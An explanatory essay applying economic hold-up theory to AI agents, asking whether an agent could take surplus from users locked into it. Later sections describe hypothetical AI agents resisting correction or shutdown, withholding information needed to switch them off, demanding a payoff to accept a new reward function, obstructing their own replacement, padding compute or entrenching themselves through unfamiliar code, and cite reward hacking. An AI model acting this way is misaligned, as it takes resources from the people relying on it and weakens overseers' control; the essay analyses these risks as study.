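# Can an AI agent take the surplus from dependence on it? Hold-up when the specific asset has goals of its own

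## What is an appropriable quasi-rent, and who is supposed to take it?

Hold-up means taking surplus from someone by exploiting an investment they have already sunk in a relationship. In economic theory, the other party to a contract does this by demanding a new price. The economists who built the theory did not face the question of whether an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective) could take a share of the surplus from its users' dependence on it. Such an agent would take its share as computing power, access or freedom from supervision, without anyone reopening a contract.

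The term "appropriable quasi-rent" comes from work on why firms own some of the assets they use and hire others. Ronald Coase had argued in 1937 that a firm takes an activity in-house when managing it costs less than buying it on the market. That left open which costs of using the market matter most. In the 1970s several economists singled out the danger that a trading partner will go back on the terms once the other side can no longer leave without a large loss. *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2016) traces the name for this danger. "Hold-up" first meant the robbery of travellers on coaches and trains. John Commons used it in 1924 for bargaining that was nearly immoral but still legal, and Victor Goldberg gave it its modern sense in 1976. *The Boundaries of the Firm Revisited* (Holmström and Roberts, 1998) reports that the most influential work of the previous two decades on why firms exist had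 centred on hold-up.

Economists usually cite the account in Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), which begins with the kind of asset that makes hold-up possible.

### Specific assets

An investment is relationship-specific when it is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. A die that stamps body panels for one Ford model is valuable to Ford but close to scrap for anyone else. An oil tanker is hardly specific, because it can carry crude for any refiner.

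Specificity often appears only after the parties have committed themselves. A steel mill can compare many power companies before it chooses a site, but once it has built beside one of them, it depends on that company. Oliver Williamson called this change the "Fundamental Transformation". *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm* (Alchian and Woodward, 1988), a review of Williamson's main book, lists other names for the resulting dependence, including "interspecificity", "reliance" and "idiosyncratic", all of which refer to the loss of good substitutes.

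Organisations that build on AI can make investments of this kind. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how companies and public bodies may fit their development processes, knowledge bases, tools, tests and staff skills to one model, agent framework or platform, and calls the result "software production lock-in". Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, look at firms that sell specialised software for law or accounting through a general-purpose agent. Such a firm might rewrite its interfaces for one provider's agent, tune its data formats to the way that agent plans, and rebuild its permissions around the provider's identity system. Much of this work loses its value if the firm changes provider.

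### The printing press

Klein and colleagues use an invented example to measure what is at stake. Party A owns and runs a printing press, which publisher B hires for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs A $1,500 a day. Buying and installing it, spread over its life, costs another $4,000 a day, so A breaks even at the agreed rate. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands.

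A quasi-rent is what an asset already in place earns above its operating cost and salvage value. For A's press, this is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. "Rent" here means a payment beyond what is needed to keep a resource where it is, not a lease payment. It is called "quasi" because the surplus exists only once A has bought the press. Before the purchase, none of the $3,000 is surplus, since A needs all of it to recover the cost of the press.

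Publisher B cannot take the whole $3,000, because A would switch to C if B paid less than C's offer of $3,500 a day. B can take only the difference between the agreed rate and C's offer, $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day. This is the appropriable quasi-rent, the part of the quasi-rent that another party can take without the asset moving to its next-best use.

| Daily rate from B | Left after operating cost | Result for A, given the $4,000 fixed cost | A's best move |
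|---|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $4,000 | Breaks even | Stay with B |
| $4,000 | $2,500 | Loses $1,500 | Stay with B |
| $3,500 | $2,000 | Loses $2,000 | Either B or C |
| $2,500 | $1,000 | Loses $3,000 | Go to C; if C did not exist, either stay or remove the press |

In symbols, let *R* be the agreed rate, *c* the operating cost, *s* the salvage value and *b* the best rival offer. The quasi-rent is *R* − *c* − *s*. The appropriable part is *R* − max(*b*, *c* + *s*), because A will stay for any rate that beats both the rival's offer and the proceeds of pulling the press out. Without C the two quantities are equal, and B can go after the full $3,000. (Klein and colleagues write at one point that A would keep the press running for as little as $1,500. That is true only of a press with no salvage value. With $1,000 a day on offer elsewhere, A would remove it at anything under $2,500.)

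In the $4,000 row, A loses $1,500 a day but still does best by staying. A bears the $4,000 fixed cost whether or not the press runs, so it doesn't affect A's decision, and B's leverage comes entirely from that.

None of this requires a monopoly in the ordinary sense. A monopoly rent is the extra value that an asset has because something keeps competitors out. In the example, dozens of firms may be able to supply a press, and A makes no profit even at the full rate. The cost of moving a machine that A has already bolted to the floor protects B from competition, so competition among suppliers before the deal does not prevent hold-up after it. Conversely, a taxi licence in a city that issues very few of them earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent, because it can pass from one driver to another without losing value.

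### Either side can be the taker

So far the publisher, B, has had the leverage. It might claim that the newspaper business is depressed and that it can pay only $4,000 a day. But Klein and colleagues think it may be more realistic for the press owner to have the leverage. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses that day's sales for good, and a replacement press takes time to find. The press owner can therefore report a breakdown, or unusually high maintenance costs, and ask for more than $5,500. The publisher would struggle to prove in court that the breakdown was an excuse. Even a threat to remove the press, in plain breach of contract, is credible, because the publisher would lose sales well before a court ruled.

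In that case the press owner takes a quasi-rent from the publisher, who has sunk money in staff, subscribers and a delivery schedule that all depend on this press. Dependence often runs in both directions, and a party in the middle can exploit two sides at once. Klein and colleagues describe oil wells and refineries joined by a single pipeline that someone else owns. The pipeline's owner can pay the well owners little more than the cost of extracting the oil, and can charge the refineries as much as their next-best supply would cost.

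Alfred Marshall recognized the danger in his *Principles of Economics* (1890). As Alchian and Woodward recount, he gave the example of a steel mill that builds near a power company and then faces a higher price for electricity. He called the part of a quasi-rent that depends on continued association with another particular resource a "composite quasi-rent." He supposed that the parties would settle the matter by haggling or by doing what was right, and did not analyze it further.

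Hold-up requires one side to depend on the other, and the other to have some control over whether and how well the service (or the payment) continues. Being irreplaceable is not enough. Alchian and Woodward consider a landowner who has let a site for a skyscraper. The building cannot move, so it depends on that particular land, but the landowner has almost nothing to threaten with because nobody can easily make the land serve the building worse. The building's owner is better placed, because they can withhold some of the rent, knowing that the land has no other feasible use while the building stands on it. Klein and colleagues make the same point about farmland, where a landlord who gains control of the irrigation can threaten a tenant's orchard.

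### Why the fear of hold-up reduces investment

Hold-up interests economists mainly because it can discourage investment, which does more harm than the transfer of $2,000 a day. If A expects B to force the rate down to $3,500, A will not install the press, because it would lose $2,000 a day, even though both sides would have been content with the original terms. A will also decline if it expects the two sides to split the $2,000 evenly, since the rate would then be $4,500 and the press would still lose money.

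Or A might install something less specific, such as a more portable press that costs $400 a day more to provide but that any publisher in the region would hire at its full cost. A is safe with that press, and if B values the service highly enough, the two of them will settle on it, even though the extra $400 a day buys only protection from each other.

Hart (2017), *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant's owner signs a long-term contract for coal with the mine's owner. The contract requires the coal to be pure, but no one can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within their rights to deliver it. The parties can renegotiate, but the mine's owner can ask a high price for switching to cleaner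 coal, because hauling coal from another mine would cost the plant's owner a great deal. If the plant's owner foresees this at the outset but can't write a contract that prevents it, they may choose a site halfway between several mines and accept the extra transport costs.

In Hart's models, the parties later bargain to the efficient outcome about the ash, so the loss comes entirely from investment that somebody avoided or scaled down beforehand. This happens with investments that a contract cannot specify, such as a boiler that burns this particular mine's coal especially well. If a contract can specify the investment, the mine's owner can pay the plant's owner up front to build next door, as compensation for the leverage the mine's owner will gain.

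Klein and colleagues add cruder costs. A publisher may keep a standby press it would not otherwise want, firms hold larger inventories, and both sides spend money to improve their position in a dispute that may never happen.

When economists refer to the "holdup problem", Brooks observes, they generally just mean this underinvestment by someone who expects not to collect the full return. It is better to separate the taking of the quasi-rent from the underinvestment, because the first does not always lead to the second. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, drop the usual assumption that people invest once and then bargain. In their model the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms, and if they are patient enough, hold-up need not lead to underinvestment. We should therefore expect underinvestment when the investment is a single irreversible step, but be less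 confident of it when investment accumulates gradually.

### Common ownership and the alternatives

The theory's main prediction is that specific assets will come under common ownership with the assets they depend on. Economists call this vertical integration when the assets belong to successive stages of production. If the publisher owns the press, there are no longer two owners who could take the quasi-rent from each other. Klein and colleagues base the prediction on the assumption that, as the appropriable quasi-rent grows, the cost of writing and enforcing contracts rises faster than the cost of running a larger firm.

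According to Hart, the buyer of an asset gets the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide every use of it that no contract settles. Once the power plant's owner has bought the mine, they can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the purchase also gives the mine's former owner, now employed as its manager, less reason to come up with ideas. As the owner, the manager could put a good idea into practice and keep the gain; as an employee, the same person needs the boss's permission and may have to share the proceeds. Integration is worthwhile when the investment it protects matters more than the investment it discourages.

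Ownership fits the prediction in many cases. Newspapers, which cannot wait for a press, generally own theirs, while book publishers, who plan months ahead and can print anywhere in the country, generally do not. Magazines fall in between and tend to use outside printers on long contracts. Oil companies own shares in pipelines, and Klein and colleagues cite a study by Jane Atwood and Paul Kobrin that found a very high correlation between a company's crude production and its share of the pipeline. In California in 1974, the operator fully owned 82 per cent of fruit and nut tree farms, where the trees cannot be moved, compared with 25 per cent of vegetable and melon farms.

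The theory's proponents chose these examples, and they call the evidence suggestive. Orchards differ from melon fields in other ways that might favour ownership, such as taking years to produce a first crop. Brooks considers hold-up well defined in theory but elusive in practice. The most famous case, involving General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body, remains contested.

Parties that do not want to merge can protect themselves in other ways. A long-term contract fixes the price, or a formula for it, before either side makes an investment it cannot recover. Reputation deters cheating because a firm that earns a steady premium from customers who trust it could lose that premium on future sales if it cheats one of them. A party can also post a bond, a sum it forfeits if it breaks its word.

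### What the theory takes for granted

In *The Hold-up Problem*, Che and Sákovics (2006) say that hold-up arises when part of the return on someone's relationship-specific investment can be expropriated, after the fact, by "his trading partner". The taker is therefore a party to the deal, as the publisher, the press owner and the mine owner are. The same is true in Hydari and Muzaffar's work on AI, where the company that provides the agent gains from the software firm's dependence.

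Economists tend to express the harm as a change in price, even when it is physical. For example, when the owner of a leased machine neglects its upkeep, Klein and colleagues treat the neglect as an increase in the "effective rental price".

A party usually takes the quasi-rent through renegotiation, in which it explicitly demands or offers a change to the agreed terms and the other side accepts or refuses. In Hydari and Muzaffar's account, a provider can also change which tools its agent uses by default and leave the headline contract unchanged. Alchian and Woodward distinguish hold-up from moral hazard, in which an agent favours its own ends because its behaviour is hard to observe. Quietly taking the quasi-rent without demanding anything might count as either.

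Finally, the asset is passive. A press does not seek the $2,000 a day for itself, so the dispute is between its owners and the people who need it. That is why ownership is a remedy for hold-up. But Hart points out that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager, now an employee, could still demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal.

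## What changes when the asset has goals of its own?

The indispensable mine manager in Hart's example has what economists call specific human capital, meaning skill and knowledge worth much more in one working relationship than in any other. Unlike a printing press, whose owner does the bargaining, a worker both does the work and bargains. With an AI agent, the two roles are separate again because a company owns the system, but the system may pursue ends that the company did not choose.

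### The peach orchard

Klein and colleagues imagine a farmer whose peaches are ripe. The crop will sell for about $400,000, and the farmer has already spent $300,000 on it. Picking should cost $45,000 and transport $5,000, which leaves $50,000 as a normal return on the farmer's capital. The pickers then form a union and refuse to work for less than $390,000.

If the farmer agrees, $10,000 is left. After paying $5,000 for transport, the farmer keeps $5,000, instead of the $350,000 needed to cover past spending and the cost of capital. Agreeing is still the better choice, because peaches left on the trees will rot and the $300,000 is gone either way. The appropriable quasi-rent is what the crop brings in above the normal cost of picking and moving it ($400,000 − $45,000 − $5,000 = $350,000). The union would capture all but $5,000 of that.

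The union can do this only if it can keep other pickers out. If a second crew would do the job for, say, $60,000, the union could ask for no more than that. The union also has to wait for the harvest, because the farmer would have grown nothing if it had named its price before the farmer spent anything. Klein and colleagues expect the farmer to stop investing after such a demand, so the union collects only once.

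An investment in people carries the same risk as the investment in fruit that the pickers exploit. A firm that pays to teach an employee its own methods loses that money if the employee quits, so the employee can threaten to quit unless the wage goes up. If the employee pays for the training instead, the firm can cut the wage later. Gary Becker proposed that they share the cost, with the employee paying a sum at the start and earning more than the market wage afterwards. Klein and colleagues reply that either side can still go back on that bargain.

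Their main solution to hold-up over the printing press was common ownership. They remark that "laws prohibiting slavery" generally rule this out for workers, so the parties have to rely on some form of contract. The farmer can buy the land, the trees and the ladders, but not the pickers. Similarly, a firm that owns a machine can dismiss an employee who neglects it, but this doesn't help much if only that employee knows how to maintain it. The firm then owns the machine but not the asset that matters, the employee's human capital. Sometimes workers solve the problem by owning the firm. Alchian and Woodward give law, architecture and software firms as examples, and attribute the pattern to the workers' skills being what is most specific to the business.

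No law forbids a company to own an AI agent, so ownership, the remedy unavailable to the farmer, seems to be available here. But the pickers' power came from control over their work as well as from scarcity. Alchian and Woodward argue that the temptation to exploit the other side grows with the size of the quasi-rent and with control over the flow of services. Workers have that control because they can simply not turn up. The land under the skyscraper is also irreplaceable, but it has no such control, and Alchian and Woodward call it "impotent".

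To take the surplus, a party must be hard to replace and able to vary what it supplies. Klein and colleagues contrast land, which a contract can easily describe, with labour, where no contract can fully specify and enforce how hard someone works. A printing press's service varies only if its owner switches it off, but an AI agent might vary its own service, since it decides how thoroughly to test code, which records to check and what to mention in its report.

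### What an owner gets

Klein and colleagues expected common ownership to end hold-up between the owners of two assets. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why it should. If a self-interested supplier sells his firm and stays on to run it, he is just as self-interested as an employee, and earlier accounts had not explained why he would behave better. Grossman and Hart also argued that buying a firm reveals nothing new about it, because an employer can arrange with a separate company any audit it could make of a subsidiary.

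They answered that an owner holds the residual control rights and so decides whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides. A printer who owns it can refuse, and so can charge more for agreeing. The two sides still reach the efficient outcome, as they did over the ash, but ownership changes how they divide the gain and therefore how much each will invest beforehand.

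Ownership also has a drawback, as with the mine's former owner, who had less reason to come up with ideas once employed as its manager. The new owner cannot fix this by promising to interfere only when it would help, because nobody can list those occasions in advance. This drawback may be smaller with an AI agent. A trained system need not become less productive because someone else has the final say, unless its behaviour aims partly at having the final say itself.

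The benefit of ownership may be smaller too. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". That definition works for a press, but an owner may not control an asset that makes choices and knows more than the owner does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

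In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) must choose one project or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would do serious damage. The principal has probability *p* of learning what each project is worth, and the agent has probability *q*. Each can raise that probability by making more effort. The principal gains *B* from her own favourite project and *αB* from the agent's favourite, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.

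A principal who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite. One who doesn't know them accepts the agent's proposal, since the alternatives are a blind choice or doing nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

If the principal is informed one time in five and the agent nine times in ten, the agent's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, even though the principal has the right to overrule any of them. With *B* at 100 and *α* at 0.6, her expected payoff is 63.2. It would be 92 if the agent fully shared her interests.

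The formula also implies that a better agent gives the principal less reason to look for herself. Being informed is worth *B* − *qαB* to her, which is 46 with the numbers above but only 10 if the agent always knows the payoffs and *α* rises to 0.9. A principal with a capable and mostly reliable agent therefore does well to check less, and the agent makes more of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal with too many activities to follow also loses control in this way.

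In the basic version of the model, the agent's wage is fixed, so the agent benefits only from the choice of project. A project might give the agent perks or useful experience, or require less effort. This isn't hold-up yet, because a principal who could easily find another agent doesn't have to tolerate much of this. But it shows how someone can own an asset, keep every formal right over it, and still have little control over what it does.

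### Legal ownership of people

Slavery removed the legal obstacle that the peach farmer faced. Laws almost everywhere treated enslaved people as objects, although they were human beings with purposes of their own. This report uses their history only as evidence about ownership and control, and implies no moral equivalence between them and AI systems.

Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, argued that the cost of supervision, which he called policing, shaped the whole institution. If supervision had cost nothing, a slaveholder interested only in wealth would have taken everything an enslaved person produced beyond what that person needed to keep working. Because supervision was expensive, slaveholders stopped short of complete control. Enslaved people held back some effort, and slaveholders sometimes found it cheaper to pay for extra output than to compel it. Enslaved people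 therefore kept a little of the surplus, even though the law assigned all of it to slaveholders.

Supervision was hard partly because enslaved people could hide what they were capable of. A slaveholder who set each person's quota according to ability would have given everyone a motive to appear weak. Barzel thinks this explains why plantations often set the same daily task for all. The strongest workers could sometimes finish by two in the afternoon, while weaker ones might exhaust themselves, even fatally, trying to keep up. He notes that because a machine does not shirk, owners would have no such reason to drive it to destruction.

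Some enslaved people bought their own freedom. If supervision had cost nothing, this would have taken a whole working life, because the price would have equalled everything a slaveholder could force out of them. But some skilled workers managed it within ten years. Barzel infers that they must have been costly to supervise, and so could produce more for themselves than a slaveholder could extract. The traveller Frederick Law Olmsted described a man who was held by an estate. The estate expected him to bring in $150 a year, but in one year he earned it $18 and his medical care cost $45. The executor offered him his freedom for what Olmsted believed was $400, and the man soon paid it by working overtime in a tobacco factory, with some help from a brother who was already free.

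This comes close to hold-up by the asset itself, because the man's poor service reduced his value to the estate until it preferred to sell. An archdeacon of Barbados said that slaveholders resisted self-purchase because they feared people would misbehave on purpose to lower their price. Barzel points out that a slaveholder had a motive to announce that he would never sell at any price, since this removed the reward for misbehaving.

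Few enslaved people in the United States bought their own freedom. Public opinion was against it, and state law often was too. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, found almost no sign of it on plantations. He traced two supposed examples to one man, John McDonogh, who in fact ran a brickyard and a building business with skilled workers. McDonogh refused $5,000 for a man he was letting buy himself for $600, which looks more like charity than business. Fenoaltea explains the wider pattern by arguing that supervision and pain can extract effort but are bad at producing care, so slaveholders relied more on rewards, including the prospect of freedom, when the work needed care.

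Barzel admits that his tests are weaker than he would like. Slavery differed greatly between societies, and he relies on productivity figures from Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that other historians dispute. Still, slaveholders did not get complete control, even with legal title, the backing of the state and the power to use violence. The evidence supports the claim that owners can lack full control when supervision is costly. It gives less support to the idea that an owned agent will capture much of the surplus, because most enslaved people could not use their knowledge of the work to gain anything like freedom. If Fenoaltea is right about care, owners of AI agents should worry most about tasks such as research and software design, where careless work is hard to spot.

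### Goals that come from training

A human employee has her own interests, so her employer has to give her a reason to serve someone else's. An AI system's designer chooses what to train it for, but a conflict of interest can still arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. They can't write a reward function that covers every situation, just as lawyers can't write a contract that does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

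Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its reward function differs at all from what people value. The system and the humans then each pursue their own goals, even at the other's expense. The system can do this without a plan or any understanding of the humans. A "strongly strategic" system is one that might rewrite its own reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people, and could openly resist correction or shutdown.

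The boat extracted no surplus from anyone's dependence on it, and a weakly strategic system will usually just waste money. But in an intermediate case, a system trained on people's approval could learn that those who rely on it heavily will approve larger requests. It would then take more from dependent users without representing dependence as such, much as the boat circled its targets without any concept of racing.

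Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss hold-up explicitly in the case of strongly strategic systems. Suppose developers discover, after the system is in use, that its reward function was wrong. When two people find that their contract calls for the wrong action, one may have to pay the other to accept a new contract, and the old one sets the terms of their bargaining. Similarly, the developers may need to have the system "bought out" of its original reward function. A system that foresaw this would have reason to increase its ability to extract a higher payoff for accepting the change. The payoff could be anything that scores well under the original reward function, not just money.

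Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the distinction between formal and real authority to the off switch. The right to switch a system off is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it, and a strategic system may have an incentive to withhold that information. They called this part of their argument speculative, because in 2018 nobody knew whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist. Later experiments bear on that question, but the argument itself shows only that an owned system could bargain against its owners if it had the necessary aims and abilities.

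### Machine, employee and AI agent

An AI agent resembles a machine in law, but it does some of the things an employee does. Some of the differences make hold-up more likely, while others make it less likely.

| | Machine | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A firm can own it outright | Nobody can own the person | A developer usually owns the model; customers rent access or run a downloaded copy |
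| Copying | The firm has to build or buy another | Impossible; a successor must learn the job | Whoever holds the files can copy the model and its stored notes |
| Retraining | Engineers can modify it, and it has no aims to change | The employer can teach skills and offer rewards, but cannot set aims | The developer can try to change both skills and aims |
| Outside options | Another user, found by its owner | Can quit and work elsewhere | No job of its own to go to; its owner can redeploy it |
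| Legal capacity | None | Can own property, sign contracts and sue | None at present |

A firm can start a second copy of an agent whenever it likes, but this gives it little protection from hold-up because the copy has the same dispositions as the first. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors do not cancel out. The same should hold for unwanted aims. The pickers' union depended on keeping other pickers out, but a farmer gains nothing from having a thousand pickers to choose from if all of them insist on $390,000. A useful replacement would have to be a different model, and adopting one means redoing the interfaces, data formats and permissions that the firm built around the old one.

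Retraining is a bigger departure from the human case, because no employer can rewrite what a worker wants. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. A designer can at least try to build an agent without the urge to shirk that comes from disliking work, as most people do to some degree. If that succeeded reliably, the agent would have no competing interests to bargain for, and hold-up by the agent would no longer be a problem.

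Hadfield and Koh doubt that developers have this much control. AI agents are products of optimisation, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite evidence both for and against language models having stable preferences. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began suggesting hiring an assassin to deal with a difficult spouse, a change nobody had intended. Usually, only the developer can retrain the model. A customer who rents access can write instructions, restrict permissions or cancel, which is closer to an employer's position than to a machine owner's.

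Having no outside options weakens the agent only in that it cannot gain by threatening to leave for a better offer. An employee can make that threat credibly because someone else will hire her. The agent could still do the work slowly, badly or incompletely. The peach pickers' demand relied only on that kind of threat, since they had no other job that would pay them $390,000.

An AI agent also cannot own a bank account or sign a contract. If a customer agreed to pay it a bonus, the money would belong to some person or company. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personhood like that of corporations, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Unless something like that happens, anything an agent takes for itself has to be something it can use without legally owning it.

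### Agent or vendor?

In recent work on hold-up and AI, the party that takes the surplus is generally a firm. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers people who let an AI agent shop, book or send messages through their accounts on digital platforms. The user spends time setting up workflows, and the company that provides the agent adapts its software to each platform. The platform can then threaten to block automated access unless it gets a larger share of the gains. In the model, a platform with an unconditional veto discourages both the user and the company from investing. The three players divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join. The player labelled "AI Agent" is the company. The software acts for the user and ordinarily claims nothing for itself.

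Treating a firm as the taker is a sensible default, and Hydari and Muzaffar do so too. Firms have bank accounts and lawyers, and they clearly seek profit. A claim that the agent itself takes the surplus needs more evidence.

Suppose a company has spent a year building its software development around one coding agent, and the agent begins to ask for much more computing power than its tasks need. If the vendor sells the computing power and trained the agent to ask for it, the vendor is taking the surplus and the agent is its instrument, like the press whose owner invents a breakdown. If the training process happened to give higher scores to longer runs, the customer still loses money, but the cause may be only a design fault. The vendor might then collect the revenue without having planned to, so the customer cannot tell from the size of the bill which explanation is right.

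The agent counts as the taker only if the extra computing power serves an aim that is evident in its behaviour across a range of situations, and that the vendor did not intend and would not endorse. The clearest evidence would be cases in which the vendor also loses. For example, if an agent obstructed its replacement by the vendor's own newer and more expensive model, that would be hard to explain as a sales technique.

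The agent must also have enough control over the service that the customer cannot refuse its demands and still get the same work. And its gain has to depend on what the customer has sunk into the relationship. If an agent wastes as much money for new customers as for locked-in ones, the problem is better described as ordinary moral hazard than as exploiting dependence. A test would compare customers who could switch tomorrow with customers who could not, with the same agent doing the same work for both.

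The vendor and the agent may both gain, and the customer's loss is the same whichever of them is responsible. But a vendor can be sued, lose its reputation or lose business to a rival. These risks restrain an agent whose aims differ from its vendor's only if the vendor notices the difference and can correct it.

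## What can be taken other than money?

Because an AI agent cannot own money, it is useful to compare it with managers of companies that belong to other people. Economists have long studied such managers. A salaried manager can rarely take the company's cash for himself, but he can spend it on things that he enjoys or that make his job easier.

### What managers take

Oliver Williamson wrote about this before he turned to specific assets. In *Microanalytic Business History*, he recalls that his 1964 thesis dropped the assumption that firms relentlessly maximise profit. It assumed instead that managers maximise their own satisfaction, which depends on profit but also on staff, perks and money for investments of their choosing. Williamson (1972) built this "expense preference" into a formal model, in which managers value some spending for its own sake as well as for what it adds to profit.

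Shareholders limit this. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, describes the limit as a minimum profit that managers must pay out in dividends to keep their jobs. Williamson later gave managerial discretion less weight because large companies had reorganised into divisions whose results a head office could compare.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) lists non-pecuniary benefits that a manager can take, including office furnishings, the respect of employees, supplies bought from friends and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". A manager who owns the whole firm pays for all of this himself. If he sells 5 per cent of the shares, a dollar of perks costs him only 95 cents, so he takes more. With a 10 per cent stake, that dollar would cost him 10 cents. An AI agent has no stake, so by the same logic it has no reason to avoid the principal's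 losses unless it was trained to or someone is checking.

Jensen and Meckling use "residual loss" for what the principal still loses after taking sensible precautions. They think a manager with a small stake in the firm probably does more harm by avoiding the effort and anxiety of looking for profitable new ventures than by taking perks.

### The quiet life

Bertrand and Mullainathan (*Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, 2003) tested what managers do when they become harder to remove. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers difficult. The laws made a raider who bought a large block of shares without the board's prior approval wait three to five years before merging with the company or buying its assets. Many takeovers then relied on selling assets to repay the loans that financed them, so the delay gave managers something close to a veto.

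Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but the law protected only the Delaware company's managers. The data covered American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995, with 224,188 observations, each of one plant in one year.

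In the protected firms, production workers' wages rose by 1.3 per cent and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. The yearly chance that a firm would close or sell a plant fell by about two percentage points, from roughly 9 per cent. The chance that it would build or buy one also fell by about two points, from between 6 and 7 per cent. The firms' overall size did not change. Their plants fell by just over one percentile in their industries' productivity rankings, and the return on capital fell by 0.8 of a percentage point from an average of 21 per cent.

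Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager preferred a quiet life to building an empire. Closing a plant means facing unions and laying people off, and opening one means learning a new business. The only sign of empire-building was that head-office staff grew by roughly a tenth, much as Williamson's model would predict.

Some of these results are fragile. The fall in the return on capital almost disappears when the analysis allows for different yearly shocks to plants of different sizes. The rise in production workers' wages is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only companies in states that eventually passed a law. The head-office figures cover only four years. But *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) offers some support for the quiet-life reading. It found that after the same laws, performance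 fell significantly only in industries with weak competition, and that wages and overheads rose only there.

The study shows what managers took when they became harder to replace, and a shareholder who watched only for expansion would have missed most of it. It doesn't test hold-up, because the laws protected managers without changing what shareholders had sunk into their firms. An AI agent might use the same protection for something quite different, since there is little reason to expect it to share a manager's dislike of confrontation.

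### What counts as taking

An agent could gain discretion, resources, access or autonomy. Each is a gain if it makes the agent better able to pursue whatever aims its behaviour serves, whether or not the agent feels anything. Principals willingly grant some of each, because an agent with none of them is useless. The part that counts as taken is what the principal would refuse to an equally capable agent replaceable at no cost.

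An employee's past wages don't make her more expensive to replace, though savings from them may help her sit out a strike. Some non-monetary gains do make the person who holds them more expensive to replace. In *Managerial Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe managers who invest the firm's money in projects that depend on them personally, and so win higher pay and more latitude. An AI agent's gains differ in how much harder they make it to replace.

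### Discretion

Discretion is latitude over how to do a task and which aims it serves. Alchian and Woodward call resources "plastic" when they leave their user a wide range of legitimate choices. Peter Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, contrasts a research laboratory, whose staff can pursue the client's objectives or their own, with a steel mill, which can do little except make steel. Plasticity creates a risk of moral hazard, whereas the risk with specific resources is hold-up. A resource can have one property without the other, as with a delivery truck, which is plastic, or a power plant beside a coal mine, which is specific. An AI agent that a firm has built its work around can be both, so the firm cannot specify every choice the agent makes or easily stop using it.

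Suppose an insurer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow report. The agent rewrites the report in a programming framework that it handles well but the insurer's engineers do not know. The report runs quickly, so the insurer has no obvious complaint. But it did not get the simpler repair it would have chosen, and its engineers will struggle to maintain the new version.

The insurer could measure such a loss by drawing a random sample of the agent's decisions and asking an independent engineer to make them again without knowing what the agent chose. The loss is the difference in value between the two sets of choices.

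How an agent uses its discretion determines whether it becomes harder to replace. An agent that writes code only one system handles well raises the cost of switching for years. A travel agent that favours a particular hotel chain costs its principal money on every trip but is no harder to replace.

### Resources

Resources are the computing power, budget, data storage and staff time that the agent can direct. They are the closest of the four to money, and the easiest to measure because someone usually receives a bill. In a hypothetical case, a drug company's research agent books 400 hours of processor time at $3 an hour for an analysis that needs only 100. It uses the other 300 hours for experiments that improve its scores on later tasks. The company loses $900, less whatever those experiments are worth to it.

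The difficulty is knowing whether 100 hours would have been enough. The company could randomly assign tight budgets to some tasks and loose budgets to others, then compare the quality of the results. If quality is no lower under the tight budget, the extra hours were unnecessary. If it is slightly lower, the company has to decide how much the difference is worth, because a thorough agent and a wasteful one can use the same number of hours.

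Computing power is like a wage in that using it doesn't make the agent harder to replace, but storage and staff time can. If the agent fills the company's storage with notes that only it can interpret, or a team of chemists learns to work in its preferred format by handling its requests, a successor starts at a disadvantage.

### Access

Access is permission to use systems, data and people. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) treats access to a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a person, as a source of power separate from ownership. An employee with access can specialise in working with the resource. Although she owns nothing, she can then threaten to withhold a contribution that nobody else can easily make.

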